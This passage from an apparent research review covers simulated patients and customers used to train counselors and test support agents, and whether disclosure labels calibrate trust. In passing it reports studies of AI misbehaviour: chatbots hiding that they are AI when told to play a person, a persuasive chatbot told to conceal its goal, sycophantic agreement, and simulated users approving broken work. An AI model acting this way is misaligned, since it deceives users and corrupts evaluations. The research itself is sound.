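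| Helping the patient take action | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| Managing the session | +0.35 | +0.36 |

Feedback clearly affected empathy. The two groups' changes differed by 15 percentage points, or 0.72 standard deviations. The improvements in reflections and questions are less certain. Neither remains significant if the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons covers all 21 of their tests, and neither was significantly larger than the corresponding change in the group without feedback.

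The fall in empathy among people who practiced alone doesn't prove that practice made them worse. Everyone met the three patients in the same order, and the last was less open about feelings, which gave people less to empathize with. Without a group that did no practice, we can't tell how much of the fall this patient caused. The patient can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because both groups met the same one.

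Louie and colleagues suggest that the AI patients' behavior also played a part. The patients resisted advice, and both groups learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients responded the same way whether or not people showed empathy, so people without feedback had no sign that empathy was worth the effort. If this explanation is right, the patients were realistic enough to convince people, but practicing with them taught the wrong lesson about empathy, which the feedback corrected.

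The measure of skill may favor the group with feedback, because the feedback model and the classifiers were trained on the same collection of expert comments on counseling. People may partly have learned to write what the classifiers score highly. Human experts who didn't know which group each person was in could check this by rating the final chats.

Participants also complained that the feedback contradicted itself, repeated points and demanded more empathy than seemed natural. One had been told not to assume how a patient felt, although the patient had stated those feelings outright. Another kept suggesting a religious leader because the patient had responded well, although the feedback advised against it. In that case, a novice had to decide whether to believe the simulated patient or the feedback.

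### When confidence and skill part ways

Practice without feedback made people more confident at exploring a patient's concerns, but they showed less empathy, which is part of that skill. Louie and colleagues ranked everyone from 0 to 99 on both confidence and skill, then subtracted the skill rank from the confidence rank. The average gap rose significantly in the group without feedback, from −11.6 to +5.7, but did not change significantly in the group with feedback.

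The study doesn't establish that feedback prevented overconfidence. The difference between the two groups' changes was not significant (p = .19), so it could be chance that only one group's change was significant.

A gap of zero doesn't mean that people judged themselves accurately. The ranks compare participants with one another, so the average gap for the whole sample would be about zero even if everyone greatly overrated their ability. The measure can show that one group's confidence rose relative to its skill, but not whether that group was overconfident by an outside standard.

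The researchers also found that the least skilled people overestimated themselves the most, which is a common finding. The method produces some of this pattern automatically. If confidence were unrelated to skill, the bottom quarter would average about the 12th percentile in skill and the 50th in confidence, so they would appear to overrate themselves by about 38 points. The top quarter would appear to underrate themselves by the same amount. An instructor still couldn't use confidence to tell who needs help, but the pattern wouldn't mean that weak counselors are especially unable to see their faults.

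The practical lesson for supervisors is to avoid using a trainee's confidence as evidence of readiness. After the last chat, 48 percent of those who practiced alone said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14 percent of those who received feedback. Yet both groups had reduced their poor suggestions by about the same amount. They seem to have learned different ideas of good counseling and judged themselves accordingly.

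Louie and colleagues tested people on another AI patient within the same session, so they can't tell whether the changes last or carry over to real clients. Some habits may not carry over. Several participants felt rushed because the AI patients replied almost instantly, and one asked about something the patient had already explained. Another thought real clients would eventually pretend to accept advice to end the discussion, whereas the AI patient kept politely refusing. A counselor who learned to recognize bad advice by a patient's refusal could miss it when a real client agrees and then does nothing.

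The Vietnamese students who practiced with an AI patient got similar examination marks to those who practiced with a human actor. This is some evidence that a program can replace an actor, but examination marks may not show how well students would do in a clinic. Supervisors could test this more fully by rating trainees' consultations with real patients without knowing how each trainee had practiced. If the trainees predicted their ratings beforehand, the same test would also measure their overconfidence.

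## Do tests with simulated people predict results with real people?

When an engineer tests a support agent on simulated customers, a good score may mean only that the agent can handle the simulation. An instructor whose students practice on simulated patients has much the same problem.

Simulated customers give a rough idea of which agents are better, but they poorly predict how often an agent will succeed with real people. Most make the agent's job too easy, though not on every task. Making them sound more human doesn't reliably make their results more accurate.

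### How a simulated customer tests an agent

τ-bench, the set of tests by Yao and colleagues that includes Mei Davis, uses a language model to play the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available and to know how much the refund will be. The agent is given the shop's policies and can use tools to read and change its database. When the conversation ends, a program checks the final database and searches the agent's messages for the refund amount.

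The engineer sees the percentage of tasks the agent passed. An agent fails if it changes the lamp correctly but never mentions the refund, or if the customer asks for the wrong lamp. The score therefore depends on the customer as well as the agent.

### Changing only the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent, based on GPT-4o, and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model.

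| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent's score rose by almost 9 points even though the agent hadn't improved. An engineer who tested last month's agent with one of these simulated customers and this month's with another could easily mistake the higher score for progress. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had already seen the benchmark in its training data.

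Even with newer models, an agent's score can depend heavily on which model plays the user. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulated users for agents to practice with, also tested agents with commercial models as the user. In a test environment called Telepathy, the same base model scored 43.9 when GPT-5.6 played the user and 24.4 when Claude Opus 5 did. In another environment, the agent scored zero because Opus 5 refused to play the user, and someone who saw only that score would badly underrate the agent.

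### The same tasks with people

Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer. To choose the tasks, they first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked 18, three at each of six levels of success, from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed. In most groups, about 40 people each tried four of the tasks with the same agent.

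The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with participants in the United States. On the 18 chosen tasks, its success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent by design, so the overall difference was only about five points. The 67.8 percent in the table is not directly comparable because it covers all the retail tasks.

The differences at particular levels were much larger. To measure them, the researchers adapted a statistic called expected calibration error (ECE):

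$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|.$$

Here *h* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *s* is the rate with simulated customers, and *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Two levels had especially large errors:

| Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

The average gap is 25.9 points, but the errors run in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel out when success is averaged over the two levels. The averages were 30 percent with simulated customers and 34.9 percent with people, a difference of about five points. An engineer could therefore have the right amount of trust in the agent overall and still trust it with the wrong tasks, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Over all six levels, the error was 15.1 points.

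Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably luck. The researchers put tasks at the 0 percent level because the agent had failed them five times in a row. An agent that could complete a task 20 percent of the time would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of these tasks would have gone better on another try with the same simulated customer. Luck explains the gap less well for the tasks at 60 percent. The agent's average on the whole retail set was higher than that, so we would expect more runs to raise the rate on these tasks, if anything. With real people, it fell to 39 percent.

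The people were also acting, following instructions about orders they had never placed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5 percent. With simulated customers, those figures were 40.0 and 48.9 percent. A real customer is less likely to forget which lamp they want, but may explain it less clearly than someone reading from a script. The 45.2 percent is therefore better evidence than a simulated score, but it isn't the success rate with real customers.

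### Whose English the simulation fits

Success also varied with the kind of English participants spoke. Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They also recruited younger adults in three other countries.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
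| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although that comparison includes only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant.

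The study can't isolate the effect of dialect, because every AAVE speaker in it was Black and every Standard American English speaker was White. The simulated score of 50 percent was almost exactly right for one group and 11 points too high for the other. Whatever the cause, a company that relied on that score would trust the agent too much, mainly with the second group, which the agent served worse.

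### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks, interacting with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and four that other researchers had trained to behave like people.

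They compared the models with people on four kinds of behavior. Communication style covers politeness and length. Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt, and error reaction covers frustration, blame and changes of plan. For each feature, such as the percentage of messages containing a polite phrase, they calculated

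$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H},$$

where *M* is the model's figure and *H* is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were in 15.3 percent, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, for a similarity of 7.

The researchers averaged the four behavior scores with two others, which measured how well the model's results matched people's success rates and how well its ratings of the agent matched people's. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

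This index is a poor way to choose a simulator for predicting success, because only one of its six parts measures how accurately a simulator does so. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index but a calibration error of 11.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as when people are compared with other people. An engineer who wanted an accurate success rate would have done better to simulate customers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it seemed less human than DeepSeek-V3.1.

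The models also rated the agent higher than people did after a conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55 percent of the rating scale for human-likeness and by 18 percent for overall performance, though it was slightly less likely than people to report that the agent had completed the task. An engineer who asked simulated customers how they liked the service would therefore get inflated ratings, even if the success rate were accurate.

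People rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check as successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check doesn't measure much of what customers care about. For example, a pass or fail result can't distinguish an agent that completed the task from one that correctly refused a request that broke the shop's policy.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar mismatch. Their three human raters read 150 conversations from a later version of the benchmark. Of the conversations the raters found satisfactory, 57.5 percent had failed, about the same as the 57.3 percent failure rate in the whole sample. *GAUGE* concludes that a rater's satisfaction can't be used to tell whether the agent succeeded. Both explanations are plausible, since a strict check can reject a good solution and a customer can't see whether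 the agent changed the right record. An engineer can find out which happened only by reading the conversations where the raters and the check disagree.

### Why a cooperative customer makes the test easy

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a person and GPT-4o each played the same customer talking to an agent about an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". Later, asked to identify the order, the person wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and added that the refund should go through PayPal. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

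Each extra exchange gives the agent another chance to misunderstand or act too soon. If an agent handles each exchange correctly 95 percent of the time, it has a 90 percent chance of getting through two exchanges without a mistake, but only a 74 percent chance of getting through six. The agent is equally good in both cases, but the helpful customer needs fewer exchanges.

Simulated customers also tend to help after something goes wrong. In an airline task where the agent found the wrong reservation, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and suggested other things the agent could do. Zhou and colleagues say such simulated customers put agents on "easy mode". The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with human customers and more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent.

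*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, late 2026), a study by a different group, found an extreme form of this helpfulness outside customer service. The study used records of real people working with agents to make software, designs and other products. One person complained that a program for a video game was "just like not updating". When GPT-5.6 Terra played that person with a new agent, it named the faulty line of code and described the repair, which left the agent much less of the problem to solve. GPT-5.6 Terra's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did.

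### Which way the scores err

In both customer-service studies, agents succeeded more often overall with simulated customers than with real ones, though only by about five points in the smaller study. The studies disagree about hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that simulation generally made agents look too good, while Seshadri and colleagues found that it made them look too bad on the hardest tasks. Luck in choosing those tasks may account for some of the disagreement.

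The studies also used different agents and different sets of tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues compared people with a single simulated customer. There is no reason to expect one correction, such as subtracting ten points, to work for every agent and task.

Simulated customers' mistakes can also make an agent look worse. *ARGUS* (2026) presents a simulator that keeps track of the customer's goals. Agents generally succeeded more often when their simulated customers made fewer mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' study, agents did worse with the four models trained to imitate people than with real people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

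A simulated customer that volunteers every detail but sometimes forgets its goal might produce the same success rate as real customers, because its helpfulness and its mistakes cancel out. The rates could then differ when the engineer tests an agent that is better at recovering from a customer's mistakes.

### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person on 50 tasks by instructing it to reveal information gradually, show doubt and get annoyed at errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt in 13 percent of its messages, about twice the human rate. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

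Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulated customer to one or two polite phrases per conversation. This brought results closer to those of AAVE speakers and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard American English speakers. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of success, but many would have moved anyway because each task had only five runs. An agent that completes a task 60 percent of the time will succeed in exactly three of five runs only about a third of the time.

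*RealUserSim* bases its simulated customers on real conversations instead. It argues that models exaggerate handwritten instructions about behavior, some much more than others. Its developers extracted 7,275 behavior profiles from more than 14,000 conversations between people and language models, then had simulators follow the profiles. Across five kinds of behavior, the simulated users matched real ones 45.3 percent of the time, up from 24.2 percent. Agents' success on τ-bench fell by a little over 3 percent on average, which might mean the test had become more realistic.

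A later comparison with people, Kantharuban and Mueller's *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), gives reason for doubt. It used 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent succeeded 61 percent of the time, and measured how far each simulator's success rate was from that figure when it imitated the same people.

| Model playing the customer | No added persona | RealUserSim profile | Kantharuban and Mueller's method |
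|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points off | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 32 | 12 |

RealUserSim's profiles made the success rate less accurate with all three models. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which turns a recorded conversation into written instructions and adds examples from similar users, clearly improved accuracy only with Gemini. They were testing a competitor and left out the example sentences that normally accompany its profiles, so the comparison may be unfair to RealUserSim. But their conclusion that a more human persona doesn't necessarily make a better test also applies to their own method, which did worse with Llama than using no persona.

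*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a check that Google researchers designed for a more basic requirement, that a simulated customer should notice bad service. The researchers collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They sent some people to a helpful assistant and others to one that misread requests and searched badly, without telling them. People reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

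The researchers then built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions, another saw examples of similar human conversations, and the third had further training on such conversations. With the bad assistant, the first shopper stayed polite and patient. The other two showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, even though the human conversations they had learned from involved only the good assistant.

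This is encouraging, because a simulated shopper that stays content with bad service can't reveal the problem. But a program trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones still identified nearly all the simulated ones. Meshi and Goldman say nobody yet knows how realistic a simulated user must be to help build a good agent.

### Planting faults in the simulated user

Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately created ten such faults, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work, favor one agent or pursue a different goal. They tested four existing methods for evaluating simulators. No method caught more than six, and the index from the 451-person study caught none.

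Their own measures caught all ten faults, but they designed the faults and the measures together, so another group should repeat the test with different faults. The older index's poor result is less surprising given that it compares general habits across many conversations, and a user who politely approves broken work may have ordinary habits.

A simulated user can make this mistake without anyone planting it. In one of the group's examples, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, while the other wrote descriptions for the user to paste into a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". An engineer who used that feedback to compare the agents would have missed the main difference between them.

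### When the simulated population changes

Engineers also use simulated customers for experiments. Suppose a company wants to know whether customers resolve more disputes with a formal agent or a casual one. It could randomly assign real customers to the two agents, so that the groups would be alike on average.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows why this may not work with simulated people. A prompt never describes a customer completely, so the model fills in the rest, and what it fills in can depend on the treatment. For example, the model might play younger customers when the agent is casual, and the company would then be testing each agent on a different population.

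In an invented example, a formal agent and a casual agent each resolve 80 percent of disputes with experienced customers and 60 percent with inexperienced ones. If 30 percent of the formal agent's simulated customers are inexperienced, compared with 60 percent of the casual agent's, the formal agent resolves 74 percent of its disputes and the casual agent 68 percent. The agents are equally good, but the formal one seems six points better because fewer of its customers are inexperienced.

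*The Illusion of Intervention* suggests looking for such shifts with negative controls, characteristics that the treatment can't affect. An agent's tone can't change a customer's age, so if the simulated customers report different ages in the two groups, the comparison is suspect. Specifying the relevant characteristics in the prompt substantially reduced the bias in the paper's tests. The engineer still has to guess which ones are relevant, and the paper recommends treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default. Running more simulated conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

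### Ranking agents instead of predicting their success

Defenders of simulated customers can argue that the simulations are useful even if they don't predict success rates. Testing with people is slow and expensive, while Bodhwani and colleagues put the cost of an automated test at a few cents per conversation. An engineer can run the same tasks after every change to the agent and quickly find out if something has broken. A test that always scores agents ten points too high may be adequate for that purpose, as long as better agents get higher scores.

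Bodhwani and colleagues offer some support for the idea that tests with simulated people predict results with real people. They tested 25 agents, built from 14 models, with a customer simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a language model rate the conversations. The ranking of agents based on these ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on the benchmark's own check of whether the agent had completed each task. When GPT-5.4 simulated the customer instead, the correlation was 0.93.

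The test was much less reliable for agents of similar quality. When two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the worse one got the better rating 31 percent of the time. For agents further apart, this happened less than 1 percent of the time. Companies often have to choose between similar agents, such as the current version and a slightly revised one. The study also can't show that the ranking would hold with real people, because all the customers were simulated.

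A cooperative customer could even reverse a ranking. Here are two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a request when it has all the details | 97% | 92% |
| Handles each follow-up question correctly | 90% | 98% |
| Success when the customer volunteers everything | 97% | 92% |
| Success when it has to ask four questions | 64% | 85% |

The simulated test would pick Agent A, and most real customers would be better off with Agent B.

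Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by how people had reacted to them in about 1,000 real sessions each, then checked whether six simulators gave the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs (36 for nine agents). The highest-scoring simulator, which used GPT-5-mini, scored 0.67. If there were no ties, it ordered 30 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly. A simulator based on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 was better at reproducing how people behave but scored 0.44, which on the same assumption means 26 pairs correct and 10 incorrect.

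Guessing would get about 18 pairs right, so both simulators were useful. But these agents were making things like web apps and games, and a language model judged the users' reactions, so the result may not hold for agents that handle refunds and flight changes. The study also measured how pleased people seemed, which may not match whether the agent did the job.

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the 451-person study, suggest that engineers could use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each area to check whether the ranking holds. For an agent that handles refunds, the results of Seshadri and colleagues suggest that these people should come from all the groups it will serve.

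## Can disclosure and training correct misplaced trust?

If tests show that a human-sounding support agent often gets refunds wrong, the company can tell customers that the agent is a machine or tell them what it does badly. Most disclosure laws only require the company to say that the agent is a machine.

In experiments, telling people they are dealing with a machine has usually lowered their trust or changed nothing. There is little evidence that this helps them tell good answers from bad ones. Telling people about a system's purpose or limits has sometimes changed their behavior, but researchers have rarely checked whether people's trust then matched the system's ability.

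### Knowing that it is a machine and knowing what to check

Suppose the agent gives 100 answers, half about changes of address and half about refund disputes. One of the address answers is wrong, and so are 25 of the refund answers. If a check always reveals an error, then

$$\text{errors caught} = \sum_i k_i\,e_i,$$

where *k* is the number of answers that customers check on task *i* and *e* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

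A label saying "AI" might make customers suspicious enough to check 40 answers, but it gives them no reason to check one task more than the other. If they check 20 of each, they catch about 10 errors (20 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.5). If they know the agent is less reliable on refunds and check 40 refund answers, they catch 20. In Lee and See's terms, knowing the agent's limits improves the resolution of customers' trust, while the label only lowers their level of trust.

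A label could still help if it made people read every answer more carefully. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

### Sales calls from a machine

The best-known experiment on disclosure predates today's chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

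Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a prejudice against machines, because the chatbot was objectively competent. If they are right, disclosure caused undertrust. But the chatbot was competent at selling, and a good salesperson can sell people things they don't need. The experiment found a large fall in reliance, but we don't know whether that reliance had been deserved, because we can't tell from purchases whether the customers who said no had missed a good offer.

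The effect was weaker when the chatbot identified itself late in the call. Late disclosure helps sales, but customers then form their opinion of the caller before they know it is a chatbot. The effect was also weaker among customers who had used AI before, so the 80 percent figure may be out of date.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers in China. A freight platform's voice chatbot called the drivers to offer work, and they were about 11 percent less likely to respond when it identified itself as a chatbot at the start. Interjections and filler words made drivers more willing to accept an order, and results also improved when the chatbot used them after identifying itself.

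The two experiments measured different things in different businesses, so the gap between 80 and 11 percent isn't evidence that people have grown used to machines. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that a company can use an "um" to win back some of the trust it loses by disclosing, even though the "um" gives a driver no information about whether the job pays well.

Companies have a financial reason to stay silent, and individuals may have a similar reason. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

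### When people already know

Many people who use a chatbot know that it is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

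| | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. Of the people who saw the label, 98 percent remembered it. But it gave them little new information, since at least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. People did not already know the chatbot's instructions, and reading them cut its influence in half.

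Even this doesn't prove that people's trust became better calibrated. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and the results don't show how many of its claims were true. If most were, a shift of 6 points might be too small. The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its secrecy together, so we can't tell which of these made people warier.

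A general warning about a chatbot's faults seems to do less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered participants' trust in it, but didn't significantly change how sure they were that they were right or whether they meant to make amends.

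The contrast between trust and influence is weaker than the title implies. With the strongest warning, people's trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations and their belief that they were right fell by 0.09. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The warning seems to have had little effect on either, although it had a slightly larger effect on whether people thought the chatbot was honest and ethical.

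Revealing manipulation may also make people distrust systems that have done nothing wrong. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface exposed the tactics of a manipulative AI adviser. People who saw this intended to rely about half a standard deviation less on the adviser, and their opinion of its ethics and reliability fell even more. By the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the manipulation, trust in AI in general had fallen whether or not people had used the interface.

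### Do labels help people tell good from bad?

To improve calibration, a label should lower trust in bad advice more than in good advice. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) labeled texts as human or AI regardless of who wrote them. Trust averaged 3.80 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. The AI label had about the same effect on texts by people as on texts by a language model, so readers were reacting to the label rather than the text.

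*Label Over Logic?* (2026) provides weak evidence that labels can make people less discerning. Without a label, readers were slightly less confident about comments that contained a logical fallacy than about sound ones, averaging 3.79 versus 3.90. With a label of any kind, this difference was no longer significant. A direct test didn't find that labels had changed the difference, though, so the loss of significance may be due to chance.

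Among readers who remembered their label correctly, comments labeled as human scored 3.69 for trust, those labeled as AI 2.88, and those with no label 2.71. The human label raised trust, while the AI label barely changed it. If the same holds for support agents, stopping companies from presenting AI as human would matter more than requiring them to disclose that it is AI.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. Correct labels brought modest benefits, and wrong ones distorted people's calibration. Readers noticed differences between styles of advice most when the advice was labeled as AI, perhaps because that label made them read more critically. When it was labeled as an expert's, they mainly noticed how readable it was.

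Labels can also mislead people about unlabeled content. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study of social media posts in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But people also became more skeptical of true claims with labeled images and more receptive to false claims with human-made images. They were using the label to judge whether the claim was true. Callers who learn to distrust a support agent labeled as AI could similarly become too ready to believe a human clerk.

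### Asking the machine

A caller who is unsure can ask whether the speaker is human, but telling a model to imitate a person makes it less likely to answer honestly. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six text models. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the models nearly always admitted to being AI. Telling them to play a 20-year-old called Jane cut the rate to under 50 percent in most of the models, and telling them never to mention being AI cut it to under 1.5 percent in all of them. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked didn't raise the rate above 25 percent.

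These models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may be more honest. But the finding matters for AI built to imitate people, because a company that gives its support agent a name and a personality may unintentionally make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

Gausen and colleagues would keep a system's identity separate from its role. A program could answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" but would have to say no to "Are you a human?". Under that rule, a simulated patient could still present symptoms and a bad temper while disclosing that it is a program if a student asked. But that disclosure would not tell the student about the program's faults, and most students already know that it is a program before they start.

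### Training crews to expect failures

People who know they are working with a machine may benefit more from training. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of training in the same simulated drone as the synthetic pilot experiments. In each of the 30 teams, an experimenter again secretly played the synthetic pilot from a script.

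All the teams saw half an hour of slides and flew a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received only basic instruction. Ten received coordination training, in which the slides encouraged them to share information and the pilot set an example during practice by sending or requesting important details after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten received trust-calibration training. Their slides described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and during practice it replied slowly, so a researcher prompted them to send the message again.

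The teams then flew five missions. Nothing failed in the first. In the other four, the pilot sometimes misunderstood messages or headed for enemy territory, and the equipment sometimes broke down, for example by cutting off a crew member's messages.

| Compared with basic training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better | No clear difference |
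| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Efficiency at targets | Better | No clear difference |
| Information offered per request | Higher | No clear difference |
| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
| Eight-question trust scale | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The efficiency result is less certain than its p-value of .007 suggests, because the analysis treated hundreds of targets as independent evidence when only 30 teams flew the missions.

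Johnson and colleagues conclude that the calibration training helped people keep their trust through the failures by leading them to expect failures. That may be true, but they didn't compare anyone's trust with how often the pilot failed. De Visser and colleagues found that trust also held up when human-like advisers got worse, and in that study it was a sign of overtrust. Lasting trust is well calibrated only if it started at the right level. The training was supposed to lower people's expectations from the start, yet Johnson and colleagues report a difference between the groups only after the last mission, and the groups didn't clearly differ on the longer questionnaire.

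The teams with coordination training ended up trusting the pilot less than those with calibration training, but they were the ones who did better than the basic group at overcoming its failures. The habit of sending information early seems to have helped more than having a particular opinion of the pilot.

This experiment also provides some evidence against Myers's worry that a very capable partner leaves trainees unprepared for a fallible one. In the project's earlier experiment, teams with an expert pilot did well, but they might have relied on its prompts. In this one, teams had the quick, helpful pilot only during practice, and its good influence lasted through five missions with a slower and less reliable pilot. However, all the missions took place in the same simulator.

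Because a person played the pilot, the experiment can't show whether people can learn the limits of real software. The warning about mistakes fairly described the script, so crews who believed it knew what to expect from the character they worked with. Trust could also have little effect on their decisions, since only the pilot could fly the drone. Well-calibrated trust is more useful to someone with an alternative, such as a contact-center supervisor who can pass a call to a human clerk.

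### A robot waiter that states its limits

Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, tested a humanoid robot that ran on its own. They recruited 120 people to order food from it three times in a mock restaurant and analyzed the answers of 113. One version of the robot only apologized when it misheard. A second then explained the problem by repeating what it had understood and saying what it had expected to hear. A third began by saying that it would seat people and take their order, and that it might misunderstand them, in which case they should repeat themselves.

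| Average rating | Apology only | Limits explained after trouble | Limits stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use it again (of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Trust in its performance (of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

People enjoyed the robot significantly more when it stated its limits in advance than when it only apologized, and they were more willing to use it again. Their trust in its performance didn't differ significantly, though the spread of the ratings suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about a quarter of a point lower to three-quarters of a point higher. Explaining the limits only after something went wrong made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

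When the robot failed to hear them, people who had been warned that this might happen repeated themselves, often with visible frustration. Those who had heard only apologies tended to wait in confusion. The researchers also checked ten conversations with each version and found eight cases of people speaking before the robot was listening, all with the version that only apologized. People who were warned seem to have adjusted to the robot's weakness without trusting it any more or less.

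The two kinds of explanation didn't get an equal test. In the same sample, the robot that explained itself afterward misheard people seven times, compared with three for the apologetic one. It also couldn't explain a problem it hadn't detected, such as failing to hear anything. This weakness is worse in a support agent, which usually doesn't detect that it has quoted the wrong refund policy, so warnings about such errors have to come in advance.

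The advance statement had the side effect of leading people to speak to that robot in longer sentences from the start, although it had said that it worked best if they kept to its questions. They may have felt more confident, or they may have copied its long, fluent greeting. If the greeting was the cause, a statement of limits can itself suggest more ability than the system has. People who hear the statement every day may also stop listening to it, as with Cha and colleagues' warnings about a robot's movements.

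### What the law requires

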